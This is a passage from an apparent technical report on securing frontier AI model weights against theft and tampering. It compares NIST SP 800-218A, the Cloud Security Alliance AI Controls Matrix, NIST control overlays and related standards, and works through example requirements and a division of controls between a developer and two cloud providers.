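People who download an open-weight model can use the signature to check the files themselves. Customers of a closed model receive only its answers and have no files to check, so the signature mainly protects the servers of the developer and its cloud partners. The signature does not prevent theft in either case, because a stolen copy with a valid signature still runs.

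PS.3.2 covers *provenance*, the record of where something came from and who has changed it. For a model, this includes the training software and any derivatives. A security lead can also use the record to see which copies exist, though the profile does not state this use explicitly. If a team fine-tunes a model for a customer and compresses the result, the new files may be as dangerous as the original if stolen, and they need the same protection.

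Provenance is harder to establish for weights than for code. A programmer can see which line of source code changed, who changed it and why. With suitable tools, a second team can rebuild the program from the same source and confirm that the result is identical. But a training step can change billions of numbers at once, and no reviewer can tell from the numbers whether the change was legitimate. Repeating the training run would be very expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations could still produce different weights.

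Booth and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They advise developers to apply normal practices wherever these work fully, do what is possible elsewhere, and document what remains uncovered. A developer can sign the training code, the data and each checkpoint during the run. An investigator could then narrow down when a file changed outside the training process. The signatures would not reveal harmful behaviour trained into the model through poisoned data, because the resulting weights would come from the approved process and carry a valid signature.

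### Turning a recommendation into a testable requirement

NIST describes the profile as "not a checklist to follow" and expects organisations to adapt it and leave out items that do not apply. This flexibility makes sense for a document that has to suit both a university group and a company with a trillion-parameter model, but it allows two developers to follow the profile and protect their weights very differently. An assessor cannot judge either developer until that developer has written its own requirements.

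The profile gives limited help because its recommendations describe what to achieve, and NIST was still considering whether to add examples of how to achieve it. NIST also plans to map SP 800-53 controls to the profile, which would give developers more specific wording to reuse.

Take the multi-party authorization in PS.1.3.R4. A weak version of the requirement might be "We use multi-party authorization for model weights where appropriate." A company could meet that with a thumbs-up from a colleague in a chat window. A version for a developer worried about insiders at SL3 might look like this, with invented numbers:

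| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Rule | The storage system releases weights to a destination outside the approved list only after two people other than the requester agree |
| Scope | Every protected model, including checkpoints, backups, compressed versions and any part of a file |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure security |
| Threshold | No unapproved releases; each approval expires after four hours; a refused request triggers an alert within five minutes |
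| Evidence | The system's settings, the storage log and the approval log for the past quarter |
| Test | Every quarter, a tester tries to copy a decoy file with no approval, with one approval, and by approving the request personally; all three attempts must fail |

Each line closes a loophole. The rule covers parts of files because a minimum size would let someone copy the weights in small pieces. It bars requesters from approving their own requests because otherwise they would need only one accomplice. Approvals expire so that nobody can save one for later. The rule names an owner because research managers under deadline pressure will sometimes ask for an exception, and someone needs the authority to refuse.

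Changes to the approved list should need two approvals, the same protection the weights have. Inference servers are on the list because they load the model many times a day, and asking two people to approve every load would be unworkable. But if one administrator can edit the list alone, that administrator can add a private server and copy the weights there without a second person's approval.

An assessor checks the evidence by comparing the two logs. If the storage log shows 412 releases to destinations outside the list and the approval log records approvals for only 409 of them, the developer has failed the requirement, even if the other three came from a harmless backup job. The developer should find out why the system allowed those three, then either block the job or add its destination to the list. The comparison is useful only if the administrators being checked cannot edit the logs.

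This requirement would probably stop a lone researcher from copying the weights through the storage system. The developer needs further requirements for the approved servers, because someone could still read the weights from those servers' memory.

### What happens when the model goes into service

The profile covers gathering data, training, fine-tuning, evaluating a model and building it into other software. Booth and colleagues exclude deployment and operation, as the main framework does. This exclusion matters less for ordinary software, since a vendor often hands the finished program to customers who run it themselves. The developer of a closed model keeps running it, and the number of copies of the weights grows at deployment, which the profile doesn't cover.

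The profile has no tasks for keeping weights secret in the memory of an inference server, vetting a cloud company's repair crews or destroying failed drives. These gaps matter when a developer trains a model in one cluster and then runs 200 copies in the data centres of three cloud companies. Even if the developer applies every recommendation in PS.1.3 to the cluster, an attacker could bypass the cluster by bribing a technician at one of the cloud companies.

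Some of its recommendations remain useful after launch. PS.1.1.R2 applies least privilege wherever a model is stored or executed. Servers can keep checking signatures. Under the RV practices, Booth and colleagues recommend logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, which can help detect distillation. They also recommend deciding in advance when to withdraw a model and return to an earlier version, which is a good plan for tampering but not for theft.

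The developer can most easily close part of this gap by adopting its own policy of applying PS.1.3 to production systems. The profile does not prevent this, and the requirement for two approvals would work there with few changes. The developer will also need standards written for running systems, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. Where another company hosts the model, Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that assigns each task to one party and states how that party will show it has done the work.

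### How much force the framework has

In October 2023, President Biden ordered NIST, through Executive Order 14110, to write the profile as a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general models that could pose serious security risks. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. That month, NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* (NIST, 2025), still described the profile as supporting the order. By April 2026, NIST had removed that description but still listed the profile as final.

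The revocation changed little for private developers, because the profile had always been voluntary for them. But it removed the instruction that had led NIST to write the profile, and with it one reason to keep the document up to date. The profile also still relies on the revoked order to define which models it covers.

NIST has meanwhile been revising the main framework in response to a different order, Executive Order 14306 of June 2025. The December 2025 draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), proposes two new practices, PO.6 on continuous improvement and PS.4 on reliable updates. It does not mention AI, model weights or the AI profile, and PS.1 still covers only code. NIST planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026, but on 13 April its project page still listed version 1.1 as final.

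A supplier that follows only version 1.2 as drafted could therefore leave its weights out, just as it could under version 1.1. A suggestion under PS.4 to prevent unauthorized returns to older, vulnerable versions of software would still be useful for weights. An attacker might make a server load last year's model, which has weaker safeguards against misuse. The old files would pass a signature check because the developer signed them. To stop this, the server also needs a protected record of which version it should run.

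Federal purchasing rules once gave the SSDF more force. A 2022 memorandum, M-22-18, required agencies to have software suppliers self-attest that they followed practices drawn from the framework. The requirement did not directly cover weights. The government released the standard attestation form in March 2024, four months before NIST finished the AI profile.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' management, ended the requirement in January 2026 through memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. In it, OMB director Vought (2026) called the earlier process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs. Agencies may still use the attestation form, and the memorandum lists SP 800-218 as a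 resource but does not name the AI profile.

Vought has a reasonable point about paperwork, since a single form for all software suits neither a calendar app nor a frontier model. But a common requirement gave every government supplier the same minimum to meet. Without it, an agency with few security specialists may ask for very little, and a large supplier may have to answer different questions from each agency.

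The memorandum also allows agencies to require a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. For a cloud platform, the list should describe the running system. It therefore covers the production systems that the AI profile leaves out, but it shows little about who can copy the weights.

An agency can still write the profile into a contract, but a clause that only requires a supplier to "follow SP 800-218A" would achieve little, because the profile lets the supplier adapt or omit its recommendations. The agency would do better to name PS.1.3, extend it to the servers that run the model, and add specific requirements such as the two-approval rule.

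## Dividing cloud security controls between developer and provider

Many AI developers keep their weights on machines that another company owns, runs or repairs. NIST's AI profile suggests that the two companies agree on who performs each security task, but leaves the division to them. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes two sets of controls that help companies divide these tasks. The Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) covers cloud services in general, and the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) extends it to AI.

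### Shared responsibility

Under *shared responsibility*, a cloud provider secures what only it can reach, and the customer secures what it configures. If a developer rents bare machines, the provider guards the building, maintains the hardware and keeps customers' systems separate, while the developer manages its own user accounts, operating systems and files. If the developer buys a managed service that runs the model, the provider also takes over the operating systems and much of the software. The division of work may therefore differ between a developer's cloud contracts.

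Many tasks also need action from both the provider and the customer. A provider can build a logging service, but the customer has to switch it on and read the logs. The provider can pass its audit even if a customer stores its weights in a folder that every employee can open.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives the text of each control and advice for developers. Six controls, STA-02 to STA-07, cover shared responsibility. STA-04 requires a provider to explain to its customers how responsibility is divided, and STA-07 requires each company to carry out and assess its own part. STA-05 is the most useful for weights because it requires an owner for every control in the matrix. The guidelines recommend a table that links each control to a role and to someone who handles problems.

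The controls use SSRM to mean "Shared Security Responsibility Model", but the guidelines for STA-02 expand it as "Supply Chain Security Risk Management", and much of the advice that follows is about vetting suppliers. A developer could follow that advice and document its cloud provider's security in detail without agreeing with the provider on who deletes old copies of the weights.

### From the CCM to the AI Controls Matrix

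Version 1.0 of the AICM came out in July 2025 with 243 control objectives in 18 domains (subject areas such as access management). The Alliance built it on the CCM, as its chief technology officer explains in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025). Version 1.1 followed in 2026 with 247 objectives. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the new version contains everything in version 4.1 of the CCM, so a company that already uses the CCM can extend that work to AI. Seventeen domains correspond to the CCM's, one of them under a new name. The eighteenth, Model Security, is specific to AI.

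The AICM labels each control by type, owner, technology layer, AI lifecycle stage and threat. The type label shows whether a control is for AI, cloud services or both. Model theft is one of the nine threat categories, so a security lead can use the labels to make a first list of relevant controls.

The matrix assigns work to five roles. A *model provider* develops, trains and distributes models, and a *cloud service provider* supplies the infrastructure that hosts them, as Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* explains. An *application provider* builds products on a model, an *orchestrated service provider* runs services that connect models to applications, and an *AI customer* uses the result. One company can have several roles. A developer that trains a model and sells a chatbot based on it is both a model provider and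 an application provider.

Each control has a short specification, which is required, and longer guidelines, which are recommended. Many of the references to weights are in the guidelines, so a company could meet the specification and ignore the advice about weights.

### Controls inherited from the CCM

The controls that do most to keep weights secret come from general cloud security:

| Control | What it requires | How specific it is |
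|---|---|---|
| **Access** | | |
| IAM-04 | Separate conflicting duties | Guidelines separate access to training data from access to weights, and want several approvers for critical changes to a model |
| IAM-05 | Give people and programs only the access they need | Guidelines suggest access that expires, without saying when |
| IAM-08 | Review access at least once a year | Guidelines suggest quarterly reviews |
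| IAM-09, IAM-10 | Separate administrators' roles and limit how long their access lasts | No time limit given |
| IAM-11 | Involve customers in granting agreed high-risk access, "where applicable" | The companies decide which roles count |
| IAM-13 | Use multifactor authentication for administrators and sensitive data | Fairly specific |
| **Keys** | | |
| CEK-03 | Encrypt data in storage, in transit and, "where applicable", in use | Requires certified encryption software but leaves confidential computing optional |
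| CEK-08 | Let customers manage their own encryption keys | Clear for the provider, but customers need not use the option |
| CEK-11, CEK-12 | Use each key for one purpose and replace it on schedule | Each organisation calculates the schedule |
| CEK-13, CEK-14 | Revoke compromised keys and destroy unneeded ones | No deadline |
| CEK-15 | Keep new keys inactive until someone authorizes their use | Guidelines want several people to approve activation when a model goes into service |
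| CEK-21 | Track every key and its status | Guidelines name keys for weights |
| **Logging** | | |
| LOG-02, LOG-04 | Protect audit logs and record who opens them | Guidelines for LOG-04 cover interactions with weights, including failed attempts |
| LOG-03, LOG-05 | Raise alerts and act on unusual activity | Each organisation sets the thresholds |
| LOG-07, LOG-12 | Decide which events to log, and log the life of each key | Guidelines for LOG-07 mention weights |
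| **Location and separation** | | |
| DSP-19 | Document where data is stored, processed and backed up | Guidelines include AI models and backups |
| I&S-06 | Keep each customer (tenant) separate, and monitor access | Guidelines list several methods |
| **Transfer** | | |
| I&S-07 | Use encrypted, up-to-date channels to move data to a hosted system | Guidelines name acceptable protocols and want a log of every model transfer |
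| DCS-03 | Get written or cryptographically verifiable authorization to move data or equipment off site | Guidelines want technical and security staff to approve transfers of models |
| **Disposal** | | |
| DSP-02 | Make discarded data unrecoverable "by any forensic means" | Strict result, open method |
| DCS-02 | Destroy equipment used off the premises, or make its data unrecoverable | Guidelines want certificates of destruction |
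| IPY-04 | State in the contract what happens to data when it ends | The companies fill in the details |

DCS-03's guidelines come closest to the rule that two people must approve any copying of weights, though the control is easy to overlook because it is in the domain on data centres. The multi-party approval in IAM-04's guidelines covers changes to a model, so it doesn't apply to a thief who only copies the file.

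The advice varies greatly in quality. The guidelines for DCS-08, on physical barriers, recommend storing weights in an isolated room and putting tamper-evident seals on the racks used for training. The encryption domain is much vaguer. For each of its 21 controls, the advice common to all roles is essentially the same six steps: write, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and review a policy. The short accompanying advice for model providers is more useful.

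### The Model Security domain

Model Security (MDS) has 13 controls. The domain dates from version 1.0, although Virtualization Review lists it among the changes in version 1.1.

| Control | Subject | Use in protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-01 | Security of the training pipeline | Guidelines restrict who can change the training code |
| MDS-02 | Scanning model files for attacks | Can find malicious code in a file |
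| MDS-03 to MDS-05 | Documenting a model and checking the documents | Guidelines include recording hash values |
| MDS-06, MDS-07 | Attacks that manipulate a model, and ways to harden it | Little |
| MDS-08 | Comparing hashes of checkpoints | Detects altered weights |
| MDS-09 | Signing models and checking signatures | Detects altered or substituted weights |
| MDS-10, MDS-11 | Declining performance and failures | Little |
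| MDS-12 | Risks of using open models | Guidelines mark it as not applicable to model providers |
| MDS-13 | Safe file formats | Reduces the risk from malicious files |

MDS-08 requires a comparison at least once a year, depending on risk, and whenever a model changes hands. If someone alters a file the day after the annual check, a developer that does only the minimum may not notice for almost a year. The much stricter MDS-09 requires a signature check every time a server loads the model from storage, which would reveal the same change at the next restart.

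MDS-13 matters because some model file formats can contain code that runs when a server opens the file. An attacker who plants such a file could use it to steal other weights that the server can read. The guidelines recommend safer formats such as SafeTensors, which stores weights without executable code.

Bregkou lists "model weights protection" and unauthorized access among the subjects of this domain. The domain's 13 specifications protect weights against tampering, but none requires a developer to keep the weights secret. The incident-response guidelines address theft more directly. Those for SEF-01 recommend an incident category for stolen models, and those for SEF-03 mention unauthorized copies. If a bank asks a developer only whether it meets the Model Security controls, the bank will learn very little from a truthful "yes" about whether someone could steal the model.

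A few AI controls are in other domains. Under IAM-16, only people who need knowledge or data may access it, including within AI systems. LOG-15 and LOG-16 require records of a model's inputs and outputs, which can help a developer spot distillation.

### A worked example with two clouds

Suppose a developer spends three months training a trillion-parameter model on a cluster it rents from Cloud A. Cloud A owns the machines and runs the storage service, while the developer manages the operating systems and the training software. The developer then copies the finished 2-terabyte model to Cloud B, which runs it as a managed service and sells access to the public.

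The developer is the model provider and Cloud A is a cloud service provider. Cloud B is a cloud service provider too, and arguably also an orchestrated service provider, since it operates the software that runs the model. The roles alone do not settle who does what, so the contracts have to. This is one reasonable division:

| Task | During training at Cloud A | During service at Cloud B |
|---|---|---|
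| Limit and review user access to weights (IAM-05, IAM-08) | Developer | Cloud B, using a list the developer approves |
| Control administrators of the host machines (IAM-10, IAM-11) | Cloud A, with the developer's approval | Cloud B, with the developer's approval |
| Create, hold and revoke keys (CEK-08, CEK-13) | Developer | Developer |
| Watch logs and respond (LOG-03, LOG-05) | Developer, with host logs from Cloud A | Cloud B, with copies to the developer |
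| List every location of the weights (DSP-19) | Developer, with reports from Cloud A | Developer, with reports from Cloud B |
| Keep other customers out (I&S-06) | Cloud A | Cloud B |
| Sign weights or check signatures (MDS-09) | Developer signs and checks | Cloud B checks at every load |
| Decide on snapshots and backups (BCR-08) | Developer | Developer |
| Approve and encrypt the transfer (DCS-03, I&S-07) | Developer | Cloud B confirms that the signature is valid |
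| Destroy data and failed disks (DSP-02) | Cloud A | Cloud B |

Cloud B handles more of the security controls than Cloud A because it runs more of the software. The developer keeps the encryption keys in both cases because they give it some control over copies of the weights that it cannot physically reach.

The developer can test this division by sending each cloud provider the same table with the owners left blank. If the provider leaves a task without an owner, or names a different owner than the developer did, the contract needs a clause assigning that task.

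### Where each side assumes the other will act

A developer that stores model weights in the cloud should create its own encryption key and allow only named servers to use it. Suppose Cloud A encrypts all storage by default with keys that it manages, and the developer considers CEK-03 done after reading "encrypted" in Cloud A's audit report. Cloud A meets CEK-08 because it lets customers manage their own keys, but nobody has switched that option on. An administrator with enough control over Cloud A's key service can therefore decrypt the weights.

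This is harder at Cloud B, whose software has to decrypt the weights to run them. An operator who controls that software may be able to read the weights no matter who created the key. Holding the key is still worthwhile because the developer can revoke it to stop Cloud B's servers from loading the encrypted files again. Copies already running in memory would continue until someone shut them down, and a stolen unencrypted copy would still work.

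When a developer and its cloud provider review access separately, neither may check whether the provider's engineers should be able to read the weights. Suppose a network card fails and one of the provider's engineers logs in to the host machine to fix it. The developer's quarterly access review covers only its own employees. The provider confirms in its own review that the engineer should have administrator rights, but does not check whose weights are on the machine.

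IAM-11 could close this gap, but it covers only the high-risk roles that the two companies have agreed on. If the contract names none, Cloud A doesn't have to ask the developer to approve anyone's access. The contract should list every role that can read the developer's storage, memory or keys. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends telling the customer when someone activates such access and why, limiting how long it lasts, and recording it in a log the customer can see. The developer then needs someone available at all hours to read the alerts. It also has to decide whether an engineer can use the access in an emergency and explain afterwards.

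The BCR-08 guidelines recommend weekly full backups and monthly archives in separate locations. Over a three-month training run, that makes about 13 weekly copies and three monthly ones. If each holds a 12-terabyte checkpoint, the developer has 192 terabytes of additional data to protect. The developer may believe that removing old checkpoints from the main folder deleted them, while Cloud A assumes that a customer who wanted the backups deleted would have changed the schedule.

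The guidelines also recommend immutable snapshots, which nobody can alter or delete until a set period ends. They protect well against an attacker who destroys data for ransom. Many backups make sense for customer records, where the greatest fear may be losing the only copy, but every backup of model weights is another copy to steal. A developer might therefore keep only the two latest checkpoints and the final model.

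Encrypting all backups with the developer's own key also makes them easier to erase. Once the developer destroys the key, every copy becomes unreadable, including immutable ones. The guidelines for DSP-02 recommend this method, called cryptographic erasure, for checkpoints in cloud storage. The method fails if a copy of the key remains in a backup of the key service.

**Disposal of disks.** A drive in the training cluster breaks, and a technician returns it to the manufacturer under warranty. The developer has no procedure for this because it owns no drives. DCS-02 covers equipment used outside an organisation's premises, so Cloud A may decide that it does not cover a drive used only inside its own building. DSP-02 does apply, but a broken drive may not respond to an erase command. Training software often saves time by keeping temporary copies of the weights on drives inside the servers,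 and these copies may lack the encryption that protects the main storage.

The guidelines for DSP-16, on keeping and deleting data, recommend destroying defective disks so that nobody can recover the data. The contract should apply this to every drive from the cluster and require a certificate with each drive's serial number. The developer should also encrypt the temporary copies from the first day of training, since it cannot encrypt them after a drive fails.

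### What the user still has to decide

Like NIST's AI profile, the AICM does not specify what kind of attacker to defend against, so a developer has to use a scale such as RAND's to decide how strict to make each control. For example, IAM-10 requires a "time limited period" for administrator access, which could mean an hour or a year. A developer aiming for SL3 might limit that access to four hours, review access every month and compare hashes every day.

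Where the specifications set a frequency, it is usually at least once a year. They don't specify how many people must approve a transfer, how long a key may last or how quickly someone must respond to an alert. I&S-03 restricts network connections to those with a documented business reason, but doesn't limit how much data those connections can carry. An attacker who takes over an approved connection could send out all 2 terabytes without breaking that rule.

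A developer aiming for SL4 has to add its own requirements as well as choose stricter numbers, because the matrix has no control for SL4's physical limit on outbound data and makes confidential computing optional.

### Why the matrix is vendor-neutral

The Alliance designed the matrix to work with any company's products. Catteddu presents it as a free, consensus-built framework that applies to all AI platforms and providers and helps AI companies earn customers' trust. Bregkou argues that organisations need vendor-neutral controls to keep up with new threats and laws, and that they can use these controls to manage cloud and AI security together.

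With the AICM, a developer that uses two clouds can ask both providers the same questions and compare the answers. It can also reuse some work done for AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. By Bregkou's count, AIC4 fully covers 210 of the AICM's 247 objectives. The Alliance has an interest in wide adoption of the matrix because it also runs STAR for AI, an assurance programme based on it.

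The disadvantage is that a neutral control does not specify which settings an engineer has to change. CEK-08 requires customer-managed keys to be available, but the menus, defaults and exceptions differ between Cloud A and Cloud B. The developer therefore needs a separate list of settings for each cloud, and someone has to recheck both lists whenever a provider changes its service.

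## Using the AI security standards of NIST, ETSI and ISO

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix and SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls, both leave most numbers for the companies that use them to set. Standards bodies have begun writing documents that adapt general security to AI. Several are still drafts, and most are written more for the many organisations that use AI than for the few that train frontier models. A security lead can still use parts of them, especially the overlay, NIST's method for adapting controls to a particular kind of system.

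### How an overlay changes a control

AC-6(7) is an SP 800-53 control on reviewing users' privileges. The number in brackets marks it as an *enhancement*, an addition to a base control, here AC-6 on least privilege. It requires an organisation to review users' privileges, check that they are still needed, and reassign or remove them where necessary. The organisation chooses which users to review and how often. A company could therefore meet the control by reviewing only its system administrators once a year, even if many researchers can also read its model checkpoints.

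In an annotated outline, which is a skeleton with some sample controls filled in, NIST (2026) proposed a standard layout for overlay entries. An entry for weights could follow that layout fairly closely. The numbers here are invented:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-6(7), Review of User Privileges |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Lifecycle phase | Continuous |
| Assumption | The company already applies AC-6 and manages accounts centrally |
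| Blank: whose privileges | Every person, program and cloud-provider role that can read weights, checkpoints or backups, use their encryption keys, or edit the list of approved servers |
| Blank: how often | Every seven days, and within one day when someone changes teams or resigns |
| Change to the requirement | Access ends automatically unless the owner of the weights renews it |
| Added guidance | Compare the access list with the storage logs; remove access that has gone unused for 30 days; nobody reviews their own access |
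| Related control | AC-3(2), dual authorization, for granting new access |

The entry includes programs because they read the weights far more often than people do. In its sample text for AC-6, NIST applies least privilege to services and AI agents, and suggests a separate identity for each training pipeline and inference service. If ten training jobs share one account, the logs can't show which job copied a file.

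A weekly review is realistic only when few accounts have access. At two minutes per account, 40 accounts take 80 minutes a week, while 2,000 accounts take about 67 hours. A company with 2,000 accounts has to reduce that number first, or its reviewer will soon approve every account without checking it.

The changed requirement makes access expire automatically because, under the original control, everyone keeps their access if a review is forgotten. With automatic expiry, people complain when a missed review locks them out. Expiry could also interrupt a training run, so the accounts that run training may need a longer renewal period and a warning before they expire.

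None of this stops a researcher who needs the weights for her job from stealing them. The overlay would need other entries to prevent that, such as dual authorization for copying weights as well as for granting access.

Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) point out in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* that an overlay can reuse NIST's existing assessment guidelines, SP 800-53A, which should make an assessor's work easier. For the entry above, an assessor could ask the personnel department who left the model team last quarter, then check the logs to see when each person lost access.

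### NIST's overlay project

In August 2025, NIST launched a project to write Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) with a concept paper (NIST, 2025). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that the project was renamed COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems) in October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September had directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays.

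The concept paper proposed five use cases, which NIST later grouped into four planned reports:

| Use case | Planned report | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | A company that screens job applications with AI |
| Adapting and using generative AI | IR 8605B | A company whose staff summarise documents with a language model |
| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | A company that builds models |
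| Using a single AI agent | IR 8605D | A company that lets an agent carry out tasks with little supervision |
| Using several AI agents together | IR 8605D | A company whose agents coordinate their work |

NIST lists model weights among the components that the overlays address. In the concept paper, NIST promised that each use case would cover protection of the model and related artifacts "as appropriate", according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Developing AI Security Control Overlays to Address Emerging Risks* (2025). This matters for some users of AI as well as for developers, because the generative AI use case includes companies that host a language model on their own premises, and a company that hosts a closed model this way holds a copy of somebody else's weights.

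The developers' overlay best fits the needs of a frontier developer. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a mapping from SP 800-53 controls to practices in two other NIST documents, the AI profile SP 800-218A and the draft AI 800-1 on misuse of powerful models. For example, it would link the profile's recommendation to consider multi-party authorization to a control with established wording and an assessment procedure.

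NIST has not published a draft of the developers' overlay. It originally hoped to publish a first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it moved the target for the general volume and the predictive AI overlay to April to June 2026. On 20 October 2026, the project page still had only the concept paper and the January outline. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources", and the developers' overlay comes after the ones for predictive and generative AI, so a developer that needs an overlay for its next model will have to write its own.

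### What the January outline contains

The outline covers the overlay for predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast events or sort cases. NIST's two examples are predicting when machinery will fail and screening job candidates. NIST starts with the attacks listed in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It then matches these attacks to SP 800-53 controls, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the controls to the use case.

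The outline works through 11 controls and lists 48 more as candidates. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline. NIST adds discussion to all 11 but fills in an organisation-defined parameter for only one, RA-05 on vulnerability scanning. It suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", so organisations must still choose the intervals themselves. The outline is an early illustration and the final overlays may be more specific, but developers shouldn't count on them for strict numbers on weights.

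Several of the 48 candidate controls would help protect weights, including encryption of stored information, isolation of running processes and records of provenance. Another, SI-23, covers splitting information into fragments and spreading them across systems. A developer could use it to store a model's files under separate administrators, so that no one administrator could copy the whole model. An inference cluster still has to reassemble the fragments to run the model, so the control would help more with backups than with models in use.

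The most relevant of the 11 worked examples is SC-7(10), which requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test its defences periodically. NIST applies it to deployment and maintenance but not to training, reasoning that the impact of exfiltration "may be lower during development and training activities" and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it there. That may be reasonable for a model that predicts machine failures, but a late checkpoint of a frontier model is worth about as much to a thief as the finished weights. A developer adapting this entry should therefore apply it from the first valuable checkpoint onward.

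NIST's guidance for the same control mostly concerns attackers who extract information by using the model, for example by sending carefully chosen inputs to reveal training data or learn how the model behaves. The method relies on a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is unlikely to include logging in to a server and copying a file. When Pillitteri and Vassilev presented the method, their 13 example risks for generative AI included poisoned data and hidden instructions in prompts, but not theft of weights. A developer that uses the method should add ordinary break-ins, bribed staff and stolen drives to the list of attacks before choosing controls.

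The taxonomy is also changing. In November 2026, NIST released a new draft under the same title that focuses on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Overlays matched to the 2025 version may need revising.

### Whether a moderate baseline suits frontier weights

NIST assumes in the outline that an AI system has a moderate impact and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. The overlay therefore lists only controls for risks specific to AI. This avoids repeating hundreds of familiar requirements, but it means the overlay depends on controls that it doesn't describe. Pillitteri and Vassilev warn that organisations don't apply every control to every component. A company may have excellent access reviews for its office systems and none for a training cluster that its researchers set up themselves.

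FIPS 199, the federal standard for categorising systems, defines a moderate impact as a "serious" adverse effect on an organisation's operations, its assets or individuals. A high impact is "severe or catastrophic", which includes loss of life. A wealthy developer that counts only the cost of retraining might reasonably rate the theft of its weights as moderate. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the same definitions support a high rating.

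Starting from the high baseline would help, but it would still omit some of the most useful controls for weights:

| Protection | SP 800-53 control | Moderate baseline | High baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | AC-6 | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption of stored files | SC-28(1) | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity checks | SI-7(1) | Yes | Yes |
| Penetration testing | CA-8 | No | Yes |
| Isolation of system components | SC-7(21) | No | Yes |
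| Dual authorization | AC-3(2) | No | No |
| Preventing exfiltration, with tests | SC-7(10) | No | No |
| Provenance | SR-4 | No | No |

This pattern makes sense for the systems NIST had in mind. Requiring two people for every sensitive action would make most government databases slower to run but not much safer. A developer of frontier weights has few objects to protect and could lose a great deal if a single copy were stolen, so it benefits much more from the same controls.

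A strong overlay can also start from a moderate baseline, since an overlay may add any control in the catalogue. NIST asked for comments on its assumption of a moderate baseline and said it intends to revisit it. NIST could keep the moderate baseline for companies that use AI and choose the high one for those that develop it. Until NIST decides, a developer can start from the high baseline and add the last three controls in the table, but it would still have to match them to the attackers it chooses to defend against.

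### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is writing another document for a broader audience. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework lists outcomes a security programme should achieve, such as protecting stored data, but does not prescribe how to achieve them. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI.

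For each outcome, Megas and colleagues propose a priority from 1, the highest, to 3. They wrote for any organisation that uses or develops AI, and their examples include restaurants that forecast demand and insurers that set premiums. The priorities for securing AI systems therefore need changing for a frontier developer:

| Outcome | Proposed priority | Advice in the draft | For frontier weights |
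|---|---|---|---|
| Manage access permissions (PR.AA-05) | 1 | Give AI systems their own permissions and apply least privilege | Keep at 1, and cover people and programs that can read weights |
| Map network data flows (ID.AM-03) | 1 | Track traffic around model registries to detect supply chain attacks | Keep at 1, and look for large outbound transfers too |
| Protect data in use (PR.DS-10) | 1 | Treat a model as being as sensitive as its data | Keep at 1, but classify weights separately |
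| Keep backups (PR.DS-11) | 2 | Maintain tested backups of validated models | Keep few copies and encrypt them |
| Protect data in transit (PR.DS-02) | 3 | Standard practices | Raise to 1 when weights move between data centres |
| Control physical access (PR.AA-06) | 3 | Standard practices | Raise to 1 for developers concerned about states |

The advice on data in use could badly mislead a developer. Megas and colleagues say that, as a general rule, a model is as sensitive as its training data and any other data it can reach while running. This works well for a hospital that trains a small model on patient records, because the model may reveal those records. But a frontier model learns largely from public web pages, so by this rule its weights would need little secrecy. Those weights can be dangerous because of what the model can do with public information, and valuable because of the computing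 used to train it. Megas and colleagues also say that AI systems will need new classifications. A developer could create one for weights, based on the harm a thief could do with the model.

The draft appeared on 16 December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it. For now, it is most useful to a security lead who already organises work around the Cybersecurity Framework and wants a list of places where AI might change that work.

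### AI 800-1 and the risk of misuse

AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, relates more directly to the reason for protecting frontier weights. It comes from what is now NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is written for developers whose models could help someone cause serious harm. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and still called the document a draft in October 2026.

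One objective in AI 800-1 is to manage the risk of model theft, which would undermine most other measures against misuse. Under this objective, the security a model needs depends on its abilities. Before building a model that it expects to be much better at biology than its last, a developer would have to ask who might want to steal it and whether present defences are good enough.

The AI 800-1 draft describes aims and practices and leaves the technical controls to other documents. It has no checklist for assessors, and there is no certificate for following it. It does fit well with RAND's scale, because it prompts developers to consider which attackers a new capability would attract, and RAND's classes describe those attackers. SP 800-53 then supplies wording for the controls.

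### ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code

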